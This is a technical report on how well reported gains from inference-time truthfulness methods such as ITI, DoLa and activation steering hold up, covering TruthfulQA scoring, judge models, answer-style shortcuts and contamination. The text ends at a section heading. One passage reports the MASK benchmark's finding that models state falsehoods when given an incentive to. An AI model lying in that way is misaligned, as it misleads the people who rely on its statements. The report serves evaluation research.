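# How well reported gains from inference-time truthfulness and hallucination interventions hold up

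## How the interventions work and how truthfulness is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Developers can try to reduce these errors with further training or by giving the model documents to consult. An inference-time intervention needs fewer resources. It changes a finished model's internal activity, or its choice of words, while the model generates text, and leaves the trained weights alone. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) says that earlier papers reported gains of 10 to 30 percentage points ("points" from here on) on the standard benchmark, TruthfulQA. The meaning of such a gain depends on what the method does inside the model and on what the benchmark counts as a good answer.

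### From text to next-token scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens so far, picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. The standard architecture is the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, also called blocks.

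Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer). Every layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back, and the running total is called the residual stream. The numbers in the residual stream, and the outputs of the parts that feed it, are the model's activations. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head compares the current token with those before it, turns the comparisons into weights and adds a weighted sum of information from those tokens. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector for "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road". A feedforward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The heads in a layer work in parallel and can do different jobs, which is why some interventions change only a few of them.

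After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a single number per vocabulary token. These numbers are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p(x) = exp(logit of x) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example of this with a four-word vocabulary for the word that follows "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

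A decoding rule then chooses the next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and would produce "the" about a third of the time. Lowering the temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the softmax, brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. Most deployed systems sample, but TruthfulQA specifies greedy decoding, so its scores describe a mode of generation that users seldom encounter. The effect on scores may be small. On the full benchmark, Sun measured 61.1% for one model under greedy decoding and 62.1% at a temperature of 0.3, a gap well within chance.

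### Adding a vector to the activations

An intervention on activations edits the residual stream, or something that feeds it, partway up the stack. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the generic form:

h′ = h + αv

h is the activation at a chosen layer and token position, v is a steering vector of the same dimension, and α sets the strength. The usual way to compute v, according to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), is to run the model on two groups of examples, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. If one group holds true answers and the other false ones, the difference should point towards truth, but it will also include anything else that separates the groups, such as length or tone.

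Leaving aside a normalisation step, a vector added after the last layer shifts each token's logit by a fixed amount, whatever the question. This is because the logits are a linear projection of everything the model's components have added to the residual stream (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). A vector added at an earlier layer passes through the remaining layers, so its effect depends on the context.

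When a benchmark scores greedy output, changes of similar size in a model's logits can raise the score sharply or leave it unchanged. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model is asked "What does pencil lead contain?" The true answer is graphite, mixed with clay, and the popular mistake is lead. After "Pencil lead contains", the model gives "lead" a probability of 0.50 and "graphite" 0.40, so their logits differ by log(0.50/0.40), or about 0.22. If steering raises the logit of "graphite" by 0.2, greedy decoding still produces "lead" and the score doesn't change. If steering raises it by 0.3, the answer changes from false to true, although the probability of "graphite" only rises from 0.40 to 0.47.

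### Subtracting a weaker distribution

The other place to intervene is the output scores. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, ran a large model and a small one side by side and chose tokens that the large model favoured more than the small one did. Their aim was better prose. Small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones, so a token that the small model likes is a little suspect. Methods aimed at truthfulness keep the arithmetic and swap the weaker run. DoLa, for instance, reads its weaker distribution off an earlier layer of the same model. With p for the normal distribution and q for the weaker one, the generic score is:

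score(x) = log p(x) − β log q(x)

The weight β is 1 in the original method. This rule fails badly on its own because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. The example below repeats the pencil example with invented numbers and an added nonsense token.

| Next token | Normal run, p | Weaker run, q | log p − log q | Passes the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lead | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.34 | yes |
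| graphite | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 | yes |
| a | 0.0999 | 0.199999 | −0.69 | yes |
| umbrella | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 4.61 | no |

By the contrast alone, the model writes "Pencil lead contains umbrella". The remedy is the plausibility constraint, which discards every token whose normal probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With the usual fraction of 0.1 the cut-off here is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. "Umbrella" goes, and "graphite" wins among the tokens that remain. (Papers often write this fraction as α, the same letter they use for steering strength. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

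Li and colleagues observed this problem in a passage about Barack Obama's birth. The good continuation was "1961", but the token "NetMessage" got the highest contrast despite a probability of three in a billion. The constraint also handles the opposite failure, in which a good token gets a low contrast. After "unic", both of their models gave the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its contrast was almost zero and bad continuations scored higher. The constraint keeps only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the top one, which here leaves only "orn", so the subtraction has no effect. The constraint thus determines the positions where the contrast can change the output, which makes it a substantial intervention in its own right.

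The premise about weaker runs is also less reliable for truth than for repetition. TruthfulQA found in 2021 that the largest models were generally the least truthful, because they had learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly. GPT-3 gave true answers to 37% of the questions at 350 million parameters and to 20% at 175 billion. Part of that gap came from the small model giving vaguer answers, but a small model is still not an obvious guide to which falsehoods to subtract.

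### Truthfulness, hallucination, faithfulness and honesty

Papers in this area use these four words loosely, and an intervention can improve one property without touching another.

Truthfulness depends on whether the model's assertions match the world. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement. The standard is literal truth, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even if astrologers believe it.

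A factual hallucination is a false or invented claim that the model presents as fact. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) defines hallucination as content that deviates from real-world facts seen during training, which assumes that the training data contained the correct fact. A repeated misconception does not fit this definition well, because the training data contained the misconception too.

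Faithfulness compares the output with a text or image the user supplied. If a worksheet wrongly lists lead as an ingredient of pencils, a summary that repeats the mistake is faithful even though the claim is false, while one that changes lead to graphite without noting the change is unfaithful even though the claim is true. A model that describes a dog in a photograph with no dog in it is unfaithful to the image, regardless of the accuracy of its general information about dogs.

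Honesty scores compare a model's output with what the model itself represents as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first give the model an incentive to state something false, for example by asking it to draft a misleading press statement. They then ask about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. Consistent replies count as the model's belief, and an earlier statement that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

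TruthfulQA scores only whether a model's answers match the facts, so a wrong answer could reflect either ignorance or a failure to report something the model represents correctly. The second possibility motivated ITI, a method that shifts selected attention heads. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate true answers from false ones. On LLaMA-7B, the probes' accuracy was 40 points higher than the accuracy of the text the model generated. This gap suggests that the model may represent some correct answers it does not report, but the two figures have different baselines, since a probe that guesses at random already scores 50%.

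### TruthfulQA's generation track

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Each question is written to invite a false answer that some people believe. Candidate questions were tested on GPT-3, and those it consistently answered correctly were dropped, which left 437. Another 380 similar questions were then written without testing. Every question comes with a set of true reference answers and a set of false ones.

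In the generation track, the model writes a full-sentence answer. A marker gives the answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed truth score between 0 and 1 ("mostly true" is worth 0.9), and a separate score for how informative it is. The second score is needed because an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that declines every question is perfectly truthful, as Lin and colleagues recognized. "I have no comment" gets a truth score of 1.0, but its informativeness is 0.1 when the question has a known answer. When nobody could know the answer, such as who will win a future election, the same response gets full marks on both.

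The main score, true*informative, multiplies the two. For the pencil question:

- "Pencil lead contains graphite and clay" scores 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0.
- "Pencil lead contains lead" scores 0 × 1.0 = 0.
- "I have no comment" scores 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1.

Many papers use a yes-or-no version that counts an answer only if both scores pass a 0.5 threshold, so the refusal gets no credit.

The true*informative score multiplies the truth and informativeness scores for each answer before averaging, so it can't be calculated from the two averages. Chuang and colleagues report that the unmodified LLaMA-33B gave true answers 62.5% of the time and informative ones 69.0% of the time. The product of those rates is 43%, but the reported true*informative score is 31.7%, because the model refused 38% of the questions and many of its true answers were refusals.

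In the original benchmark paper, the largest version of GPT-3 was truthful on 20.4% of questions under the default prompt. A "helpful" prompt, which told it to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, raised that to 58.1%. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so most of the gain came from answers that were true but uninformative. When only a truth percentage is reported for an intervention, readers can't tell whether its gain came about the same way.

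### Judge models

Human marking is slow, so most papers use a judge model, a language model that labels the answers. Lin and colleagues built GPT-judge by further training a version of GPT-3 on about 22,000 labelled answers to the benchmark's own questions, and trained a similar model to mark informativeness. They reported that GPT-judge matched human truth labels 90 to 96% of the time on answers from models left out of its training data. It did worse on longer answers, with agreement falling to about 80% when GPT-3 wrote in the style of a blog post. That weakness probably matters more now, because chat models tend to give long answers.

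Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steering off Course* that OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 models this judge needs. Recent papers therefore use their own judges, and the choice of judge affects the scores. Sun had one set of greedy answers marked several ways. Llama-3.3-70B passed 59% of them under its default instructions and 83% under a more detailed rubric, while Qwen-235B passed 70%. Scores from papers with different judges are therefore not comparable, and even a before-and-after difference within one paper depends on how accurate its judge is.

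### The multiple-choice track

The multiple-choice scores need no judge, and the model writes nothing. The tester computes how probable the model finds each reference answer as a continuation of the question, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The three scores in use differ in what they do with those likelihoods. Suppose some intervention halves the likelihood of one false answer to the pencil question:

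| Reference answer | Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil lead contains graphite. | true | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Pencil lead contains graphite and clay. | true | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Pencil lead contains lead. | false | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Pencil lead contains lead and wax. | false | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Pencil lead contains a soft metal. | false | 0.001 | 0.001 |

MC1 is 1 if the single designated true answer, here the first, scores higher than every false answer, and 0 otherwise. Before the change, the designated answer scores 0.005 and a false answer scores 0.008, so MC1 is 0. It rises to 1 after the change because the designated answer then outscores all the false ones.

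MC2 is the share of total likelihood that falls on true answers. It starts at 0.008/0.019, or 0.42, and ends at 0.008/0.015, or 0.53.

MC3 measures whether true answers rank above false ones. When it is computed as the fraction of true answers that rank above every false answer, it rises from 0 to 0.5.

This one modest change moved the question's three scores by 100, 11 and 50 points. Averaging over 817 questions smooths out such jumps somewhat, but MC1 is still the most sensitive to small changes. DoLa lowered MC1 at one model size, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to the metric's winner-takes-all rule. Multiple-choice scores also need not move with scores on the generation track. In one of the ITI paper's comparisons, true*informative rose by 13 points and multiple-choice accuracy by 0.2.

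The meaning of "MC1" has also changed. Many testers now show the model all the options at once and ask it to pick one, which is a different task that allows test-taking shortcuts. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, from the benchmark's creators, recommends a two-option version instead.

### Replication, ablation and transfer

Later tests of a published gain are of different kinds, and a failure means something different in each.

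A replication repeats the original test as closely as possible, with the same model, prompt, metric and task. If the replication fails, the original number is in doubt. Da Silva and colleagues reran DoLa on LLaMA-7B, one of the models in the original paper, and MC1 rose from 0.26 to 0.32, just as first reported.

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to test whether that part produces the gain. Li and colleagues replaced ITI's truth-related direction with a random one, and the true*informative score was 31.2%, compared with 30.5% with no intervention and 42.3% with the real direction. This supports ITI's explanation, because it shows that the gain depended on the direction and not just on disturbing the activations. An ablation can also undermine a method's explanation by showing that the gain persists without the part credited for it.

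A transfer test shows whether the gain holds when conditions change. Da Silva and colleagues ran one by applying DoLa to nine other models. Poor results there would limit how widely the LLaMA-7B figure applies, without making it wrong.

Four conditions can change between an original test and a retest:

- **Model.** The change that matters most is from a base model, trained only to continue text, to an instruction-tuned model, further trained to follow instructions and answer users. The second kind usually starts from a much higher truthfulness score and has less room to gain.
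- **Prompt.** GPT-3's 38-point swing came from the prompt alone. Worked examples placed before the question can also shift the starting score.
- **Metric.** This covers the choice between generation and multiple choice, the formula, and the judge.
- **Task.** A direction learned from misconceptions may or may not help with trivia, long-form writing or describing a picture.

Retests often change several of these at once. When Sun tested DoLa on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both the model and the judge were new, and Sun had to rewrite the method because the official code did not work with Llama 3. The test found no gain, which is good evidence about using DoLa on that model but much weaker evidence about which of the changes removed the gain.

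## Weaknesses of the TruthfulQA benchmark

A higher TruthfulQA score doesn't always mean that a model makes fewer false statements. Under the "helpful" prompt, GPT-3 gained most of its points by refusing more questions. A score can also rise because a model uses clues in the answer options, shifts towards the style of the benchmark's true answers, or was trained on the items. Whether any of these weaknesses affects a published gain depends largely on how the tester computed the score.

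### Guessing with the question hidden

The multiple-choice options alone often give away the answer. Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout) and Mark Kurzeja examined 256 of the MC1 questions in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) and found two rules that pick out the right option without any factual knowledge. Only one option is correct, so the first rule is to eliminate any option that, if true, would make another true as well. The second rule is to choose the odd one out, since the list often contains several versions of the same false belief.

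One real item is "Can water be turned into wine?" In shortened form, the options are:

- A: No, it can't.
- B: Yes, through miracles.
- C: Yes, Jesus did it.
- D: Yes, it can.

If B or C were true, D would be true too, so the first rule removes B and C and leaves A and D. The second rule leaves only A, the single "no". TurnTrout's decision tree applies both rules and guesses from the smaller of the two sets they leave, so here it picks A, the correct answer.

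Random guessing gets 22.4% of these questions right, and the odd-one-out rule gets 73%. The full tree reaches 79.6%, about a point below the best score TurnTrout could find for any model at the time. The 79.6% is a theoretical score for someone who applies both rules perfectly, and TurnTrout adds that a labelling error may make it slightly too high. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when it applied the rules without seeing the questions.

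The benchmark's creators responded in January 2025 with a binary-choice version, which offers one true and one false answer. They picked the false answers by hand to match the true ones in format and length where possible. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* also argues that models had probably not been exploiting the old format much. Scores on the two versions were very similar across models, and nearly all models did better with two options than with the full list. If the extra options gave away the answer, capable models should have done better with the full list. But this last comparison is weak evidence, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and less than a quarter with the full list.

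Their point about scoring is much stronger. Under the original scoring of Lin and colleagues, the model sees only one answer at a time, so it can't compare answers to find the odd one out. TurnTrout's rules therefore can't explain MC1 and MC2 gains computed in the original way. The near-duplicates make that version of MC1 harder, because the true answer has to outscore every wording of the false belief. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) counts up to 13 answers per question. The shortcut is a concern for results from tests that show the model all the options at once.

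### Clues in the wording of one answer

Likelihood scoring gives no protection against clues within a single answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, looked for such clues in the binary-choice version, using six features of the answer text:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No"
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges, with words like "probably"
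- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

They fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs the six numbers and outputs a probability, to the 1,580 answers from 790 questions. They trained it on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this so that each fifth was tested once. The classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Its input included neither the questions nor any facts about the world.

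Most of the signal comes from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, accuracy drops to 58.2%.

This pattern is partly legitimate, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. The questions are about misconceptions, and the right response to a misconception is often "no". But a model can therefore gain points by becoming more negative in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "No, water cannot be turned into wine" a likelihood of 0.004 and the most likely "yes" answer 0.006. An intervention that makes every answer beginning with "No" 1.6 times as likely raises the first figure to 0.0064, above the second, so MC1 for this question goes from 0 to 1. The same intervention would push the model towards denying that water can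 be turned into ice. This would seldom lower its TruthfulQA score, because few of the benchmark's false answers open with a negation.

A more powerful classifier scores higher. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the binary-choice items to choose between the two options without seeing the question. It got 83% of the other half right. But a language model can recognise some true statements without the question, so part of that 83% may come from what the model already knew.

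In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. They showed three strong models only the options from the multiple-choice version and had them pick an answer, then guess the question. The models chose correctly on 83% of items, but they usually worked out the question too. They found the answer without recovering the question on only 6% of items. Ten models that took the test normally scored lower on those items than on the rest (60% against 78%), so shortcuts of this kind don't appear to have inflated ordinary scores.

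The two sets of findings are compatible. Balepur and colleagues tested models by prompting alone. The six-feature classifier and the trained Qwen model show what a system can gain by fitting to some of TruthfulQA's answers, which is closer to how ITI and many steering vectors work.

Namjoo and colleagues also built a cleaned version of the benchmark using a procedure called Audit-Prune. It scores each pair of answers by how strongly it reinforces the patterns the classifier relies on, removes the worst pair, refits the classifier and repeats. Once the classifier's accuracy is close to chance, the procedure puts back any removed pairs that don't make the classifier accurate again. The cleaned version, TruthfulQA-476, keeps 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy on it is 52.2%.

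The 14 open models tested rank in much the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. The pruning was uneven across topics. It kept only 6 of 22 superstition questions and 3 of 16 nutrition questions, but 78 of 100 in the general misconceptions category. It also targets only six hand-picked features, so other clues may remain.

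### Directions learned from TruthfulQA answers

Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for testing, with none of its examples used in training or prompts. They suspected that models shown examples would score higher than their real-world truthfulness justified. TurnTrout reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 95.5% on the multiple-choice version after seeing 256 worked examples, when the best score otherwise was 80.8%. In many intervention papers, researchers don't follow Lin and colleagues' rule. They compute a direction from the activations on some of TruthfulQA's true and false answers, add it to the model, and measure the gain on other TruthfulQA questions.

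The usual safeguard is to develop a method on some questions and test it on others. *DISCO* (2025) builds steering vectors from 376 questions and tests on 243 others, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses 408 for estimation and 409 for testing. ITI uses cross-validation, which rotates questions between the two roles. These splits stop a method from benefiting from the answers to its own test questions, but it can still benefit from a style that runs through the whole benchmark.

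A simplified calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose the activation for an answer is a sum of parts: t if the answer is true, n if it opens with a negation, and a remainder that averages out. The average over true answers then contains t + 0.25n, and the average over false answers contains 0.06n. Subtracting one from the other gives the steering vector:

v = t + 0.19n

A random split leaves roughly the same imbalance in both sets of questions. The vector will contain some n whichever questions it is built from, and n will help on the test questions about as often as on the training questions. The six-feature classifier shows this, since it scored 68.9% in cross-validation that kept both answers to a question in the same fold.

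The claim that this effect inflates the published gains of interventions is an inference. Namjoo and colleagues tested one step of it, for classifiers that read a model's representations. They trained classifiers on nine models' representations of TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on 131 new pairs with the style reversed. In these pairs, the true answer is a short, plain assertion, and the false one is longer, hedged and opens with a negation. The Llama-3.2-3B classifier chose the true answer in 27% of the reversed pairs, compared with 63% of 131 pairs written without regard to style. Five of the nine classifiers did worse than chance on the reversed pairs. Training on the cleaned set instead raised the Llama classifier's score on the reversed pairs to 45%, while training on random subsets of the same size gave 24%.

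A classifier trained on TruthfulQA can depend heavily on style, at least for some models. The other four classifiers scored between 59% and 63% on the reversed pairs. Reversing the style required some strained false answers (one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice"), which may be confusing for reasons other than style. A direction that works well for reading truth from activations also may not work as well when a method adds it to them. Recomputing an intervention's direction from the 476 cleaned pairs would test the inference more directly.

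*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) identifies three properties besides negation that tend to accompany truth in the data used to train probes: how likely a statement is as text, whether it fits the beliefs of the character the model is playing, and whether it complies with instructions. Its tests use datasets in which each property conflicts with truth. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends accepting a steering dataset only if it passes an answer-only check like the six-feature audit.

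One result, however, suggests that directions learned from TruthfulQA capture more than a preference for negation. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) took a classifier and steering vectors learned from TruthfulQA and applied them, without relearning, to multiple-choice versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the method beat both the unmodified model and ITI on MC2. The answers to trivia questions are mostly names, dates and places, so a general preference for "no" should help little there. The result doesn't settle how much of the gain on TruthfulQA itself comes from style.

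### Test items available online

TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and newer models may have trained on it. Balepur and colleagues estimated how many of its items are online by searching Google for each question together with its correct answer. GPT-5 then judged whether the results contained the test item itself, not just the relevant fact. They found 47% of TruthfulQA online this way. When they checked the method against human labels across twelve benchmarks, 86% of the items it flagged were online, but it missed many others that were online too, so the true share is probably higher.

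Finding an item online doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it, and exposure doesn't seem to have made TruthfulQA easier. The ten models averaged 76% on the items found online and 78% on the rest. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the same comparison gave 85% and 75%, as one would expect from memorisation.

The risk from memorised answers is smaller still for interventions, because the tester compares the same model with and without the change, and memorised answers raise both scores. But an intervention could gain points by drawing out correct answers that the model had memorised but wasn't giving. Training overlap changed a measured gain in one of the later retests of these methods.

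### The loss of the original judge

The generation track avoids the problems of multiple choice, but it depends on a judge. Lin and colleagues trained the original one, GPT-judge, from the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which OpenAI sold as Curie. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company shut down Curie on 4 January 2024, along with every model that customers had fine-tuned through its old system, so nobody can now recompute older generation scores with the same judge.

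The old judge may also have been biased by style. About 6,900 of its training examples were TruthfulQA's reference answers, which have the same imbalance in negations. It could have learned from them to favour answers that begin with "No", and would then have marked some false answers in that style as true. This too is an inference. The judge's high agreement with human markers suggests that any such bias was modest on ordinary answers, but that agreement was measured on unmodified models, and an intervention might shift a model's style further.

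Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, trained open replacements for the truth and informativeness judges using Llama-2-7B. Ai2 warns in its documentation that they may not work well on prompts outside the benchmark's fixed set. Featherless' *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multi truth judge* is a later open model that checks each answer against a reference answer and covers five languages. Other researchers prompt a general-purpose model to mark the answers.

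Even people find TruthfulQA answers hard to mark. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), human annotators agreed on 82 to 86% of TruthfulQA answers, compared with 93 to 99% on two sets of more ordinary factual questions. For Llama-3.1-70B, the human majority accepted 55% of the TruthfulQA answers, while a majority of model judges accepted 48%. This 7-point gap is as large as some gains that papers report for interventions.

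### How much room is left

A gain of 30 points is possible only when the starting score is low. ITI achieved its gain of that size on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA that started at 32.5% on the combined measure, true*informative. In Lin and colleagues' study, a human participant with internet access gave true answers to 94% of the questions, and 87% of the answers were both true and informative. A model that already scores 85% on the combined measure can gain only about 2 points before it matches that person.

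The last few points before a perfect score are also a weak measure of truthfulness. In each of two outside checks for the original paper, checkers disagreed with 6 to 7% of the reference answers, although Lin and colleagues suspect that the checkers were sometimes wrong. Other answers can go out of date. TurnTrout found that 19 of the 256 questions had no clear time frame, including one about when the most recent pandemic occurred. Sampling error also matters, since a score of 90% on 817 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points either way, although comparing two methods on the same questions can narrow it.

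By January 2025, the benchmark's creators thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on the binary-choice version, and that model is now several generations old. Smaller open models still had room to improve, and AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* page, which covers 150 models from the first version of a public leaderboard for open models, lists MC1 as not yet saturated. Interventions on activations need access to a model's internals, so outside researchers mostly test them on open models, where gains are still measurable. Those gains don't reliably predict how much the same method would improve a leading commercial model.

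The relationship between model size and truthfulness on TruthfulQA has also changed. Early results found that larger models were less truthful, which suggested a fault that an inference-time intervention might correct. The benchmark's creators now report that the highest-scoring models are often the most capable, and that even among recent base models, the larger ones seem to do better. Ordinary training has already removed much of the fault in newer models.

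## Shifting attention heads toward true answers

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) is meant to narrow the gap between what probes can detect in a model's activations and what the model writes. It finds the attention heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then shifts those activations toward the ones associated with true answers during generation.

### How ITI finds and applies its shift

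Li and colleagues compute the shift once, before the model generates anything:

1. They join each TruthfulQA question to each of its reference answers, true and false, which makes almost 6,000 pairs. They run the model on every pair and record the output of every attention head at the last token. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every pair yields 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers.
2. For each head, they train a probe to tell true pairs from false ones on four fifths of the data, and measure its accuracy on the remaining fifth.
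3. They rank the heads by probe accuracy and keep the best K.
4. For each head they keep, they average its vectors over the true answers and over the false answers, then subtract the false average from the true one. Scaled to length 1, this difference of means is the head's direction, θ.
5. They measure how much the head normally varies along θ. This is the standard deviation, σ.

While the model writes, ITI changes the output h of each selected head at every new token:

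h′ = h + ασθ

The number α sets the strength. Each head's output then passes through a matrix, Q, into the residual stream, x, so the attention step of a layer becomes:

new x = x + sum over heads of Q(h + ασθ)

For the heads that ITI leaves alone, θ is zero.

Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 by testing a range of values on small samples of TruthfulQA questions. With these settings, ITI shifts fewer than 5% of LLaMA-7B's heads, but it moves each of them a long way. For example, an invented head with only two numbers in its output might average (0.6, 0.1) over true answers and (0.2, −0.2) over false ones. The difference is (0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5, so θ is (0.8, 0.6). If σ is 0.4, ITI moves the head 15 × 0.4 = 6 units along θ, which adds (4.8, 3.6) to its output. This shift is twelve times the gap between the two averages and takes the head well outside its usual range. The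 model can probably tolerate this because the other 976 heads still work normally.

The shift ασθ is the same for every question, so a developer can store it in the model as a constant, which adds almost no computation during generation. ITI's code repository links to models prepared this way. In *honest_llama*, likenneth points out that these models don't exactly match the published method, because the stored constant also acts on the prompt, while ITI edits only the tokens that come after it.

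### The original gains on LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

The published numbers come from several protocols. In the one that used the least training data, ITI learned from only 5% of TruthfulQA, about 40 questions. LLaMA-7B's true*informative score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%, but its multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%.

The same 5% of questions helped more as worked examples in the prompt than as data for ITI. This few-shot prompting reached 49.5% on true*informative without changing the model's activations, and adding ITI raised the score to 51.4%. With 40 labelled questions and LLaMA-7B, ITI therefore added 13 points to a plain prompt but only about 2 to a few-shot prompt. ITI does have the advantage of keeping queries shorter, since worked examples lengthen every one.

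Li and colleagues also used two-fold cross-validation, learning from half of the benchmark at a time. LLaMA-7B reached 42.3%, about the same as with 40 questions, but its multiple-choice accuracy rose further, to 28.8%.

The largest gains were in two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA. One of them, Alpaca, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract calls this an improvement in "truthfulness", but both figures are true*informative scores, so extra refusals can't account for the rise.

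Refusals matter more for the other model, Vicuna. Its truth score rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, a gain of 33 points, while true*informative rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, a gain of 22.5. Dividing true*informative by truth gives the share of true answers that were also informative:

- before: 51.5 / 55.6 = 93%
- after: 74.0 / 88.6 = 84%

(Some papers compute true*informative as the product of the two average scores. In that case the same division gives the informative share of all answers, and the fall is the same size.)

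On 817 questions, these figures correspond to about 421 answers that were both true and informative before ITI and 605 after it. True but uninformative answers rose from about 34 to 119. Most of the gain on Vicuna was therefore useful, but a reader who saw only the truth score would overestimate the useful gain by almost half. The prompt probably contributed to the rise in uninformative answers, because it invited the model to reply "I have no comment". Li and colleagues describe the trade-off and suggest tuning α to balance it.

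### The direction and the choice of heads

Li and colleagues also tried a random direction, which barely helped, and the direction given by the probe's own weights, which crosses the boundary between true and false most directly. The probe direction reached only 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for the difference of means. So a direction that works well for classifying answers may not work well for changing them. This may be because a probe can rely on small, consistent differences that the model itself barely uses.

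The ranking in these results has held up, but the sizes of the gains have not. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on LLaMA-7B with a different judge. A random direction raised the score from 23.1% to 23.7%, the probe direction to 27.6%, and the difference of means to 29.9%. A single random direction is a fairly easy control to beat, and later researchers have used stricter ones.

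ITI chooses its heads by probe accuracy, so the poor performance of the probe direction raises doubt about that step as well. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, varied the number of heads on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model scored 28.5% on MC1 without intervention. With ITI it scored 31.4% with 10 heads, 33.9% with 30 and 32.8% with 48, but fell below the unmodified model with 100 heads (25.2%) and with all 1,024 (17.8%). At this strength, the intervention clearly has to be limited to a few heads, but Zhan and colleagues found heads that worked better than the ones ITI chooses.

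### Transfer to other questions

Li and colleagues then applied the heads, directions and settings learned from TruthfulQA to LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU. MMLU already has wrong options. For the other two datasets, they had GPT-4 write a plausible false answer to each question and tested whether the model ranked the true answer above it.

| Dataset | LLaMA-7B | With ITI | Change |
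|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 51.3 | +4.7 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 91.1 | +1.5 |
| MMLU | 35.7 | 40.2 | +4.5 |

These gains are further evidence that directions learned from TruthfulQA capture more than its style, but they are much smaller than the gains on TruthfulQA. All three tests also measure a preference between given answers, so they don't show that LLaMA-7B would write true answers to trivia questions more often.

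A larger gain on TruthfulQA also doesn't guarantee better transfer to other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with their Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT) method, which raised LLaMA-7B's true*informative score by 19 points. The model's scores on Natural Questions (50.6% to 52.5%) and MMLU (35.0% to 36.9%) each rose by 1.9 points. The set-ups can't be identical, since the unmodified model's score on Natural Questions differs by 4 points between the two papers. Even so, most of ACT's extra improvement seems to be specific to TruthfulQA.

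### ITI as a baseline in later papers

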